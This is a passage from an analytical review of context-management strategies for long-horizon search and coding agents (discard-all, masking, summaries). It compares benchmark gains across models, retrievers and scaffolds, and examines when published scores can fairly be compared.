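(The multi-agent system splits the question among specialised agents, so it is not context management.)

StepFun notes that the strategies that took more steps scored higher, and infers that intensive context management turns computation into performance. But the gain per extra step varies more than fivefold. Keeping the first and last rounds took 113 more steps than summaries and gained one point, while discard-all took another 58 steps and gained eight. Summaries took the fewest steps of StepFun's strategies, but in DeepSeek's results they gained little for the steps they added. Scores also affect step counts, because an agent that hasn't found the answer keeps searching, so a strategy that leaves many questions unanswered will have a high step count for that reason alone.

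The number of steps doesn't fully explain the gains, because strategies with equal budgets score differently. *GLM-5* reports that masking old results and discarding everything at a second threshold beat discard-all alone at every compute budget tried, with a final score of 75.9%. Feng and colleagues found that context management added little when turn budgets were small, and that some strategies scored below the unmanaged runs. An agent with only a few dozen turns does better using them in one long attempt than losing its progress halfway.

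Steps are also a poor measure of compute, because a step takes more compute when the model has more to read. The invented run from the first section adds 4,600 tokens per round. Over the 27 rounds that fit in its window, the model reads an average of 61,000 tokens per round. With discard-all at 32,000 tokens, it restarts every seven rounds and reads an average of 15,000 tokens per round. The managed agent could therefore take about four times as many rounds for the same amount of reading.

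A managed run can therefore take more steps but use fewer tokens. In *When History Is Multimodal*, Su, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3.5 Flash with a single scaffold on 200 BrowseComp questions, three times each. Unmanaged runs scored 59.8% and used an average of 1.03 million tokens, not counting text that the provider had cached from earlier calls. Discard-all scored 71.3% with 0.79 million tokens, and masking, which the team calls a sliding window, scored 73.8% with 0.71 million.

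Extra compute, at least as measured by tokens, can't explain gains in runs that used fewer tokens. Fresh attempts can't explain all of the gains either, because masking keeps the agent's reasoning and still gained 14 points, slightly more than discard-all. The remaining explanation is the shorter context, which may help because the model uses it better or because the agent can take more steps with fewer tokens. Su and colleagues give no step counts with these scores, so their comparison can't separate these two explanations.

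### Discard-all and pass@k

To explain why discard-all works well, StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* suggests that the method "functions as a test-time pass@k strategy" because the model reasons from scratch "until a self-verified path is found". The agent does make repeated attempts, but the comparison with pass@k is misleading about how it chooses between them.

True pass@k uses the answer key to pick out any correct answer, whereas under discard-all the agent's first answer is final. In the invented example, each attempt gives a right answer 28% of the time, a wrong one 12% of the time and none in the remaining 60%. With four independent attempts, pass@4 is 1 − 0.72⁴, or 73%, while discard-all scores 61%. As the number of attempts grows, pass@k approaches 100%, but discard-all can never exceed its terminal precision, 70% here, because every task ends with the first answer.

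*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-122B scored 40.25% on BrowseComp without context management. Around 15% of its runs exceeded the context window, and another 15% exceeded the limit on tool calls. Discard-all context management raised the score to 46.50%. The score rose to 56.07% with two full discard-all runs and 63.90% with four, counting a question as correct if any run answered it correctly.

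Three more runs and an answer key thus added 17.4 points, nearly three times the 6.25 points that discard-all added. Most of that gain depends on the key, since a majority vote among the same four runs, which needs no key, scored 51.85%.

StepFun's phrase "self-verified" still has some basis, because a model's final reasoning can partly indicate whether its answer is correct without the answer key. Xia and colleagues sorted answers by whether that reasoning presented them as meeting every clue in the question. In Qwen3.5's BrowseComp runs without context management, 74% of the answers presented as meeting every clue were correct, compared with 6% of those presented with a clue still unconfirmed. An agent that answered only when its reasoning presented every clue as confirmed, and otherwise searched until its context was full, would get much of the benefit that StepFun describes.

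But discard-all does not enforce this. If the agent expresses doubt about its answer at 20,000 tokens, the scaffold still accepts the answer. Restarting whenever the agent expressed doubt would add a verification step. In the eight-run experiment, removing the runs that ended with the agent expressing doubt or giving up before taking a majority vote raised Qwen3.5's score from 52.7% to 62.3% and GLM-4.7's from 52.3% to 56.3%.

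### Which failures context management removes

Xia and colleagues sort failed runs into four types. The agent may give up and say it can't solve the question, give a wrong answer while acknowledging in its reasoning that some clue remains unconfirmed, give a wrong answer that it believes meets every clue, or give no answer because it has reached the context limit or the turn budget. A judge model classified the runs by reading the final answer and the reasoning just before it, and agreed with human experts on 98.7% of a sample of 300.

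For each of two models, the table compares unmanaged runs with runs using either of two techniques, triggered at 32,000 tokens. All runs were limited to 100 turns. The masking row shows a method the team calls "discard-all", although it removes only tool results and keeps the last one. For the managed runs, the share of confident errors is 100% minus the shares of the other outcomes.

| Model and technique | Correct | Gave up, or wrong with doubts | Wrong but confident | No answer | Tool calls |
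|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, none | 35.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, summary | 46.6% | 2.4% | 13.0% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, masking | 44.6% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 17.0% | 40.8 |
| GLM-4.7, none | 33.8% | 58.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 27.7 |
| GLM-4.7, summary | 49.0% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 41.6% | 62.8 |
| GLM-4.7, masking | 46.0% | 33.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 46.3 |

With summaries, agents almost never gave up or gave doubtful wrong answers. For Qwen3.5, these outcomes fell by 51 points, but correct answers rose by only 11.6 points, and runs that were still searching when the turns ran out rose by 38. For GLM-4.7, the same outcomes fell by 56.8 points and correct answers rose by 15.2. For both models, roughly one in four of the runs that would have stopped too early succeeded instead.

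The same figures explain the odd pattern of finish rates and precision in the AgentSwing experiments. Qwen3.5's unmanaged runs all finished, counting those that gave up, and were right 35% of the time. With summaries, the finish rate fell to 62% and terminal precision rose to 75%. Most of that rise comes from agents that keep searching until their turns run out instead of ending with a bad answer, so it overstates the improvement in judgment. The real improvement is the 11.6 points of new correct answers.

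Xia and colleagues conclude that context management is a form of test-time scaling that works by limiting how much unsuccessful searching stays in the context. As evidence, they had a judge model label each step of a run by whether the reasoning showed repeated failure or a lack of progress. Runs with more of these steps were more likely to end in surrender or a doubtful wrong answer than other runs of similar length. Longer runs were also more likely to end this way than shorter runs with a similar share of these steps.

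These are correlations, and a hard question will produce both a long record of failure and a bad ending. Two further results make the explanation more convincing. Early stopping was also common in failed runs on questions that the same model solved in at least four of five tries, so difficulty can't be the whole cause. Telling the agent to keep searching also changed almost nothing. Both that prompt and a summary allow the agent to continue, but only the summary removes the failed searches from its context. This is the most direct evidence that the content of the history affects the score, separately from the number of steps the agent may take.

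Shortening the context further does not always raise accuracy much, however. When the team lowered the threshold for Qwen3.5's summaries from 64,000 tokens to 32,000, accuracy went from 45.0% to 46.6%, a change smaller than the variation between repeated runs at the higher threshold. The share of runs that stopped too early fell from 20.2% to 2.4%, and the average number of tool calls rose from 41.7 to 57.7, but nearly all the runs that no longer stopped too early ran out of turns instead. Some of them might have succeeded with a larger turn budget, and both Feng and colleagues and StepFun allowed several times more turns.

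More turns would not prevent confident errors, because the agent stops as soon as it believes it has the answer. The share of these errors did not fall under either technique, and with masking it rose from 11.6% to 19.0% for Qwen3.5. Some agents that would otherwise have given up kept searching until they found a wrong answer that seemed to fit.

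## How the gain varies with model, search tool and task

Developers report that context management raises BrowseComp scores by anywhere from 0.8 points, for Kimi K3, to 17.5, for one of the Iris agents, but they use different scaffolds, techniques and context windows. The gain could still be constant within a single setup, in which case a reader could subtract it from a managed score to estimate the unmanaged one. The masking study by Zhang and colleagues is a good test of this because they changed the model and the search tool and kept everything else the same.

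### One masking rule across models and search tools

The models had between 4 billion and 284 billion parameters, and the masking rule always kept the last five tool results. On BrowseComp-Plus, Zhang and colleagues combined the models with three retrievers, the parts of a search tool that pick documents from the collection. BM25 matches keywords. The other two, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and AgentIR-4B, match by meaning, and AgentIR-4B is tuned for search agents.

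The table gives each unmanaged score, with the gain from masking in brackets. A dash marks a combination without a result.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding | AgentIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23.6% (+6.3) | 41.9% (+5.8) | 48.1% (+10.8) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.9% (+6.6) | 46.1% (+9.6) | 54.9% (+8.1) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.7% (+6.2) | 48.0% (+5.7) | 63.3% (+10.0) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | – | – | 62.9% (+11.7) |
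| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 45.5% (+2.7) | 55.9% (+10.4) | 72.5% (+3.7) |
| OpenResearcher-30B | – | – | 68.6% (+2.6) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | – | 79.4% (+0.1) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | – | 80.5% (+3.8) |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | – | – | 80.7% (−1.1) |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained 2.7, 10.4 or 3.7 points, depending on the retriever. The gain also differs between models of the same size. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has the same architecture and number of parameters but gained 11.7 points with AgentIR.

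Zhang and colleagues divide the results into three regimes. With BM25, the agent finds too few of the documents that contain the answer, so removing irrelevant text can't help much. Gains are largest when a good retriever finds the evidence but the model has trouble picking it out from the rest of its context. Once the score without context management passes about 70%, the model already mostly ignores irrelevant text, and masking is more likely to remove something it needs.

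The regimes describe the results only roughly. The team puts the BM25 gains at 6.2 to 6.6 points regardless of model, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained only 2.7. Among the three models with unmanaged scores of 79% to 81%, gains ranged from −1.1 to +3.8 points. Part of the downward trend also comes from chance, because an unlucky unmanaged run both lowers the starting score and raises the gain. But chance usually moves a score on an 830-question benchmark by only a point or two, so it can't explain the whole drop in gains from 11.7 to −1.1 points. The team calls the framework descriptive rather than predictive.

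On live-web benchmarks, masking can raise or lower the same model's score. It lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 4.8 points on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions, but raised it by 8.0 on xBench-DeepSearch and 2.4 on BrowseComp-ZH, which is in Chinese. The GAIA scores are consistent with a set of 103 questions, so the loss is about five questions. If masking changed the outcome on 15 of the 103, chance alone would often produce a difference of four. The loss is therefore weak evidence that masking harms the model on GAIA, but a gain of ten points there looks very unlikely.

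### Repaired and broken answers

Masking turns some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with AgentIR, it corrected about three answers for each one it made wrong. Given the net gain of 11.7 points, that implies roughly 18 answers corrected and 6 made wrong per 100 questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the ratio was about one to one, so the changes nearly cancelled out and the net gain was 0.1 points. With masking, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made 53.5 more tool calls per question and GPT-OSS-120B made 68.7 more.

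With masking, the agent read less text across all turns on questions where its answer changed from wrong to right. It read more where its answer changed from right to wrong, because it searched again for pages that masking had removed from its context.

To find out why masking usually does little damage, Zhang and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier part of the text as it writes. Across three models, past reasoning received 53.7% of the attention and past tool results 25.6%, although tool results make up most of the history. The latest result received about 10%, and results more than two turns old received about 0.7% each. Agents also seldom reopened pages from the middle of a run and mostly returned to the newest page or the first. Masking therefore removes text that the model has largely stopped using. But attention is only a rough measure of importance,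 because a page that receives little attention for thirty turns may still contain a fact needed for the answer.

The team also tried to predict which cases masking would rescue, using only features of the unmanaged runs. They measured how often the predictor ranked a rescued case above one that masking did not rescue, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.80 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with AgentIR but 0.54 for Qwen3.5-4B with BM25. For some setups, then, even a detailed record of the unmanaged run is little use for predicting where masking will help.

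These results cover only one technique with one setting, and the study includes no proprietary models. Other techniques, such as summarization or discard-all, could produce a different pattern with the same models and retrievers.

### Harder and longer tasks

In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 544 questions from links between more than seven million Wikipedia entities. They chose obscure entities and clues that fit many candidates, then removed questions that an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 could solve repeatedly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 10.0% on the remaining questions without context management, compared with 58.8% on BrowseComp. Its successful runs averaged 61 tool calls, up from 35 on BrowseComp.

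The best strategy combined discard-all with a check that the answer met every condition in the question. It added 14.0 points on BrowseComp and 6.8 on LoHoSearch. The team takes the smaller gain on LoHoSearch as a sign that current context management is inadequate for harder questions. However, discard-all alone added only 8.3 points on BrowseComp and 2.4 on LoHoSearch, so much of both gains came from the check, which is a verification step rather than context management. The 2.4-point gain is also not much larger than its standard error, which is about 1.9 points for a difference between two independent sets of runs on 544 questions.

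Which benchmark shows the larger gain also depends on how the gain is measured. Discard-all recovered 20% of the questions the agent had missed on BrowseComp but only 3% on LoHoSearch. As a percentage of the starting score, the gain was 14% on BrowseComp and 24% on LoHoSearch.

Longer tasks can increase the gain even when each part is no harder. *ContextBudget* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) joined between 2 and 32 separate questions into one task and gave the agent a window of 8,000 tokens. Each question was worth up to one point, depending on how much the agent's wording overlapped with the reference answer. With two questions, Qwen3-30B scored 0.94 without context management and 0.92 with summaries. With 32 questions, it scored 0.21 without context management and 2.85 with summaries. On BrowseComp-Plus, the same kind of summary raised this model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points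 and lowered that of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B by 1.1.

The gain can be largest at intermediate window sizes, not in the tightest windows. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) gave agents a running list of the size and age of each part of their history, and let them move parts into storage and read them back later. On 75 long tool-use tasks, the managed agent scored 86.7% and the unmanaged one 84.0% when the tasks involved little text, but 50.7% and 22.7% when they involved about 128,000 tokens. When the team instead varied the window on a fixed set of BrowseComp-Plus questions, the gain was largest at intermediate sizes, because the list takes up scarce space in a very small window and the unmanaged agent keeps its evidence anyway in a large one.

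In the team's main BrowseComp-Plus test, with a window of about 12,000 tokens, ordinary masking lowered the score from 39.3% to 38.0%. So a technique that added ten points in one scaffold can add nothing in another, even on questions from the same benchmark.

### Different agents need different treatment

In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a separate context manager, called AdaCoM, for each of four agents. AdaCoM is a small language model that can delete, rewrite or merge any part of the history before the agent's next step. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the agent answered correctly, and left the agent unchanged.

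The table shows average accuracy over three runs on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions. In the "own summary" runs, the agent rewrote a summary of its progress at every step. The last column shows the average length of the context after AdaCoM edited it.

| Agent | Unmanaged | Own summary | AdaCoM | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6% | 11.6% | 35.3% | 7,000 |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 5,200 |
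| Kimi-K2 | 18.6% | 30.4% | 36.2% | 3,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8% | 19.6% | 26.2% | 1,900 |

The same summary method raised Kimi-K2's score by 11.9 points and lowered GLM-4.5-Air's by 21.0. With AdaCoM, all four agents improved, by between 2.8 and 17.6 points. GLM-4.5-Air fell from first place to third.

The managers learned to let raw tool results accumulate and compress them only occasionally for GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Max, but to condense the history after nearly every step for Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3. Yi and colleagues infer that stronger agents benefit from seeing more of the original text, while weaker ones need a shorter context to reason reliably. The order in the last column fits this, but there are only four agents, and the two weakest differ by less than a point.

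Agents also fail in different ways. On average, 42.6% of Kimi-K2's tool calls per question were repetitive, so a manager that records earlier attempts helps it a lot. Managers trained for the other agents helped GLM-4.5-Air little because they compressed its history too much. Even so, agents using another agent's manager scored higher than they did with no manager in 23 of the 28 combinations.

The AdaCoM gains partly reflect training on the benchmark. The team trained the managers on 680 other BrowseComp-Plus questions and gave them extra reward when the agent found the reference documents. Without training, the same small model lowered the average score from 24.2% to 22.0%.

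### Coding and mixed work

Controlled studies of coding agents have mostly found small gains or losses. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared masking, summaries and no context management on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, using one scaffold and five model configurations. Masking changed the solve rate by between −4.0 and +2.8 points, and summaries by between −9.0 and +3.2. The largest gain and loss under each technique came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which improved with its reasoning mode off and got worse with it on. Only these losses were statistically significant.

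The clearer benefit was that cost fell by about half in most configurations. On a second scaffold, masking performed badly until the team raised the number of tool results it kept from 10 to 58.

In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran three open models nearly 35,000 times in total. They set the trigger threshold low enough that about 85% of unmanaged runs would pass it. On SWE-bench Verified, the threshold was between 13,000 and 21,000 tokens. This makes *p* about 0.85 in the identity gain = *p* × (*m* − *u*), so a small gain can't be due to rare triggering. Masking at the threshold raised Qwen3.5-35B's solve rate from 53.0% to 53.7%. Summarizing the whole history instead lowered it from 53.0% to 42.0%, which works out to a loss of about 13 points on the affected tasks.

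The results differed for the other models. Masking after every step lowered Qwen3.5's score by only 1.7 points and raised GLM-4.7-Flash's by 0.3, but it lowered Devstral's by 17.0. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, 11 of 12 techniques lowered Qwen3.5's success rate by 5 to 13 points. Satish and colleagues suspect that an agent fixing a bug can recover what it needs from the code, whereas command-line work depends more on earlier outputs.

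Nearly equal scores could also come from solving different tasks. With masking followed by a summary, Qwen3.5 solved 52 of 100 SWE-bench tasks instead of 53, but it gained seven tasks and lost eight. Some of these changes are due to randomness between runs, even though the team counted a task as solved only if at least two of three attempts succeeded.

Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, also showed little change. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that the model solved 73.87% of SWE-bench Verified with its full context and 73.27% with compaction at 32,000 tokens.

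Larger gains do occur in coding. *AutoCompact* (2026) reports that compaction at a fixed length lowered pass rates by 1.6% and 0.9% on two benchmarks, while a model trained to choose when to compact improved on the base model by 9.2% and 5.0%. The training runs included the coding work that followed each compaction, so the model may also have become better at coding. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) evaluates a compaction system for small models with limited context windows, using pairs of sessions long enough to trigger compaction. Compaction raised the number of solved tasks from 27 to 35 in one batch of 60 pairs and from 15 to 19 in another of 42, though the second increase is well within what chance could produce.

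In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a paragraph of guidance and two tools for managing their own context. One tool replaces the history with a summary, and the other replaces single tool results with short notes. The comparison runs had no context management. Each mixed session combined programming exercises, multi-step scientific coding problems and facts to remember over more than 100 turns. Nearly every model got the exercises and facts right, so the table counts only the 80 scientific coding steps. The hard sessions added software repairs and command-line tasks, for a total of 51 scored items. Cost is the change in price per session.

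| Model | Mixed: unmanaged → managed | Cost | Hard: unmanaged → managed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 → 77 | −43% | 35 → 39 | −16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72 → 71 | −31% | 34 → 37 | −58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76 → 71 | −48% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 → 70 | +2% | 35 → 31 | −19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 73 → 65 | −16% | 32 → 32 | +15% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49 → 50 | −1% | 31 → 29 | −6% |
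| Muse Wonder | 56 → 53 | +20% | – | – |

Across all models, self-management lowered the number of correct steps in the mixed sessions from 475 to 457 out of 560 and barely changed the number in the hard sessions, from 167 to 168. With only three sessions per setting, differences of a few steps for one model mean little. Sonnet got eight fewer steps right in the mixed sessions with self-management, although it replaced its history in only one of the three.

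Cost varied much more than success. Opus shortened its history three or four times per mixed session and saved 43%. Haiku and Muse Wonder never used the summary tool in these sessions. Muse Wonder's small edits to its history added to its bill, because providers charge much less for text they have cached from the previous call, and a change near the start of the history makes everything after it count as new.

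### Why coding gains are often smaller

In the mixed sessions, the unmanaged context grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens, well below the limit of one million, so no run needed context management to finish. Context management could raise the score only by helping the model work better with a shorter history, and only if that benefit outweighed the harm from losing what the edits removed.

Coding agents also keep much of their work outside the context. Edited files survive both when the scaffold deletes the conversation and when the context overflows. In the experiments in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, a session that exhausts its window still submits its changes to the test suite. A search agent that overflows, by contrast, may have nothing to submit. The term *u* in the identity is therefore often higher for coding, which leaves less for context management to recover.

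Longer runs may also help some agents less than others. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that summaries made Qwen3-Coder's runs 15% longer, perhaps by hiding signs of failure that would otherwise have led it to stop, but its solve rate rose by only 0.4 points. Search agents gained far more from their extra steps in experiments by Xia and colleagues, where many runs without context management had stopped too early.

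The choice of technique also explains some of the contrast. The largest search gains often came from discard-all, while these coding studies mainly tested masking, summaries and partial deletion.

### Subtracting a typical gain

A fixed correction for context management should work best in the masking study, where the benchmark, scaffold and technique stay the same. Across the 17 combinations of model and retriever on BrowseComp-Plus, the average gain from masking is 6.1 points. Subtracting 6.1 from each score with masking gives an estimate of the score without it that is off by 3.0 points on average, and by 7.2 points for Tongyi-DeepResearch.

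Subtracting a constant from the masked scores also leaves the differences between models unchanged, although masking can change those differences. With AgentIR, Tongyi-DeepResearch leads Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by 17.8 points without masking and by 5.0 with it, and any fixed correction to the masked scores would keep the lead at 5.0.

A percentage correction has the same weakness, because the managed score is 27% above the unmanaged one for Qwen3.5-4B with BM25 and 1% below it for Tongyi-DeepResearch. A separate correction for each benchmark and technique would not be enough either, because the same summary method helped Kimi-K2 and badly hurt GLM-4.5-Air on the same questions.

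By the identity, an accurate correction requires knowing how many tasks reached the threshold and how many of those the agent would solve with and without context management. Logs of the managed runs contain the first two numbers. They also give a lower bound on the unmanaged score, apart from chance, because tasks that the agent solved before the threshold count in both scores. If 30% of tasks reached the threshold and the agent solved half of them, the unmanaged score could be at most 15 points lower. The actual difference depends on how the agent would have done on those tasks with its history intact, which only unmanaged runs can measure.

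## When two reported scores can be compared

No fixed correction converts a score obtained with context management into one obtained without it, so readers have to compare published scores as reported. Two scores are comparable for a particular claim if the evaluations match in everything that could change the result, except what the claim is about.

### What has to be equal

| Claim | What has to be the same | What may differ |
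|---|---|---|
| One model is better than another | Questions, judge, tools, search service, blocked sites, turn or token budget, and the scaffold with its context management | The model |
| One complete system is better than another | Questions, judge, blocked sites, and some limit on cost or time | The model and all the software around it |
| A developer's new model improves on its last | Everything listed for two models, usually in the developer's own scaffold | The version of the model |

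When comparing whole systems, it is fair to compare a score with context management to one without it, because how a system handles its history is part of what its developer built. Both systems still need the same limit on cost or time. Otherwise, the system that uses more has an advantage that isn't visible in the scores.

Comparing complete systems can give a very different result from comparing models in the same scaffold. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports results on ResearchRubrics, a set of 101 open-ended research tasks with expert-written marking criteria. StepFun's model scored 65.3 in StepFun's own scaffold, while Gemini DeepResearch, a finished Google product that StepFun ran through its website, scored 63.7. But when StepFun ran Gemini 3.0 Pro in the same scaffold as its own model, Gemini scored 50.1, more than 15 points behind. StepFun attributes Gemini's lower score to searching too little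 in that scaffold and relying on internal knowledge.

Even when two models are tested in the same scaffold, which one scores higher can depend on the scaffold. *GLM-5* reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, in two scaffolds. In Terminus-2, GLM-4.7 scored 41.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3%. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, GLM-4.7 scored 32.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 46.4%. Each comparison is fair, but it shows only which model is better in that scaffold. *Step 3.5 Flash* lists 41.0% for GLM-4.7 and 46.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in a single table row. In *GLM-5*, the first figure is from Terminus-2 and the second is from Claude Code, so the 5.4-point gap between them doesn't match the gap in either scaffold.

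A developer should find it easiest to support a claim that its new model beats its last one, because it can test both with the same scaffold, search service and judge. The claim is harder to support when the scaffold improves between releases. On BrowseComp with context management, Zhipu lists 67.5% for GLM-4.7 and 75.9% for GLM-5. GLM-5 got its score by combining masking with discards, which worked better than discard-all alone. If GLM-4.7 used discard-all alone, some of the 8.4-point improvement came from the scaffold.

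### Eight models with both scores

The main results table in *Step 3.5 Flash*, from February 2026, has BrowseComp scores in both conditions for eight models.

| Model | Unmanaged | Managed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 74.9% | 14.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.0% | 67.5% | 15.5 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 51.6% | 69.0% | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 67.6% | 16.2 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 47.4% | 62.0% | 14.6 |
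| MiMo-V2 Flash | 45.4% | 58.3% | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 37.8% | 59.2% | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 57.8% | 20.8 |

With context management, the eight models gain between 12.9 and 21.4 points, but only three of the 28 pairs of models change order. GLM-4.7 falls behind Step 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, both of which it led by less than a point without context management. Gemini 3.0 Pro goes from 7.6 points behind MiMo-V2 Flash to 0.9 points ahead.

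Comparing one model's managed score with another's unmanaged score can reverse their order. The lowest managed score, 57.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, is higher than every unmanaged score except Kimi K2.5's. In 25 of the 28 pairs, the model that ranks lower without context management comes out ahead when its managed score is compared with the other's unmanaged score. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, would appear to beat GLM-4.7 by 5.8 points, although it trails by 15.0 when neither model has context management and by 9.7 when both do. These reversals occur because the average gain, 16.6 points, is larger than all but two of the 28 gaps between unmanaged scores.

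It is easy to mix managed and unmanaged scores by accident. The same table has a managed score for GPT-5.2, 65.8%, but no unmanaged one. That score ranks fifth among the managed scores but would rank first among the unmanaged ones. In the plain BrowseComp row, *GLM-5* puts its own model ahead of Kimi K2.5, by 62.0% to 60.6%, but the 62.0% includes masking. GLM-5's unmanaged score is 55.3%, which is 5.3 points behind Kimi K2.5 if Kimi K2.5's score is also unmanaged.

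Feng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 71.3% on BrowseComp-ZH with AgentSwing managing its context, higher than several proprietary models. They list Gemini 3.0 Pro at 66.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 62.4%, both without context management. In their own runs without context management, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 61.6%, lower than both. Their claim is sound for the complete system, but it is weak evidence of how the models themselves compare.

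The eight-model table collects figures from different developers, each with its own scaffold, which may limit the comparisons it can support. StepFun marks the scores for Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as coming from unofficial sources, and those two models also have the largest gains. Without them, the gains range only from 12.9 to 17.4 points, and two of the remaining 15 pairs of models change order, both involving GLM-4.7.

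The stable ranking is also weaker evidence about the models than it seems. A good search tool raises a developer's scores both with and without context management, so a model can rank high in both conditions because of the tool. In the masking study by Zhang and colleagues, a better scaffold alone raised scores without context management by 11 to 13 points, more than Kimi K2.5's 8.6-point lead over the next model. Most of these figures also appear in *GLM-5*, but that does not confirm them, because they match to the decimal point and both companies almost certainly quoted the same sources.

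### Differences between two managed scores

Comparing managed scores only with other managed scores removes the largest distortion, but "managed" covers many settings. Steel.dev's public BrowseComp leaderboard lists two developer-reported managed scores for Qwen3.5-397B, 78.6% with discard-all and 69.0% with a simpler strategy called context folding. That 9.6-point difference is as large as many gaps between models.

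Two scores can come from the same technique but use different trigger thresholds. DeepSeek discards the history at about 102,000 tokens and StepFun at 72,000, a value it set specifically for BrowseComp. Xia and colleagues varied the threshold for Qwen3.5 with everything else fixed. When they raised it from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 41.8% with masking, and from 48.2% to 44.2% with a rule that keeps the latest rounds and summarises when the history grows too long. Both drops are about the size of the variation between repeated runs, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

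The turn budget varies even more. With context management, StepFun allowed 1,000 steps, Feng and colleagues 400, and Xia and colleagues 100. StepFun limited its unmanaged runs to 400 steps, so the runs behind its 17.4-point gain differed in budget as well as in context management. This probably matters little, because the unmanaged agent took 86 steps on average in StepFun's test on 200 questions, and few runs can have come near the limit. Anthropic instead limited tokens, to 10 million per question for Claude Opus 5, according to Steel.dev. At the invented run's rate of 4,600 new tokens a round, that would allow more than 2,000 rounds if each token counts once toward the budget, and far fewer if the history counts again every time the model rereads it.

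The judge model differs too. Zhipu used o3-mini, Xia and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7. A lenient judge raises the score of every model it grades, so leniency distorts the comparison when a table combines scores from different judges.

The search service also affects whether two scores can be compared. On BrowseComp-Plus, a better retriever nearly doubled GPT-OSS-20B's score without context management, a far larger gain than context management added. The same problem applies to live-web search services, which are less transparent. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many developers' models, runs four models on BrowseComp with four search providers and several search budgets. Its best result as of August 2026 was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 at high effort with Perplexity's search and up to 25 turns. Anyone quoting that figure should include the search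 provider and budget.

Differences in site blocking are the hardest to correct for. If one team blocks the pages that host the benchmark's answers, as the Iris team does, and another does not, adjusting for thresholds or turns would not show how many points the second team gained from access to those pages.

### How much scores vary by chance

Some of the difference between two scores is luck. If a model has accuracy *p* on questions of a certain kind and the benchmark contains *n* of them, the standard error of its score is

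√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. The table gives this margin in percentage points.

| Questions | At 70% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 | ±5.9 |
| 200 | ±6.4 | ±4.2 |
| 1,266 (all of BrowseComp) | ±2.5 | ±1.7 |

When two scores come from separate sets of questions, the margin of error on their difference is about 1.4 times the margin on either score alone. It is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to lower both scores, and paired tests take this into account.

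Averaging several runs reduces the error from randomness in the agent's behavior, but not the error from the choice of questions. StepFun averaged three runs for its search results, and Xia and colleagues averaged five. If a set of 100 questions is unusually hard, more runs on the same questions won't correct for that.

Most readers want to know which agent is better at finding obscure facts in general, so the larger margins, which treat the questions as a sample, apply even when a team runs all 1,266 questions. If a claim is only about those questions, the only error left is the variation between runs. Xia and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.6 points between Qwen3.5's unmanaged runs on 100 questions. If that figure shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, as is usual, a single run on the full benchmark would still have a standard deviation of about one point.

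### When outsiders rerun the models

Outside reruns test whether a model's score is similar to the one its developer reported when the scaffold is different. Feng and colleagues reran DeepSeek-V3.2 and Tongyi-DeepResearch on 200 random BrowseComp questions, and Xia and colleagues reran GLM-5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 on 100. In the table, "best managed" means the highest score in each source with any context management technique.

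| Model and condition | Developer's figure | Rerun | Difference | Questions in rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, unmanaged | 51.4% | 43.5% | −7.9 | 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, discard-all | 67.6% | 58.0% | −9.6 | 200 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch, unmanaged | 43.4% | 48.0% | +4.6 | 200 |
| GLM-5, unmanaged | 55.3% | 44.6% | −10.7 | 100 |
| GLM-5, best managed | 75.9% | 60.0% | −15.9 | 100 |
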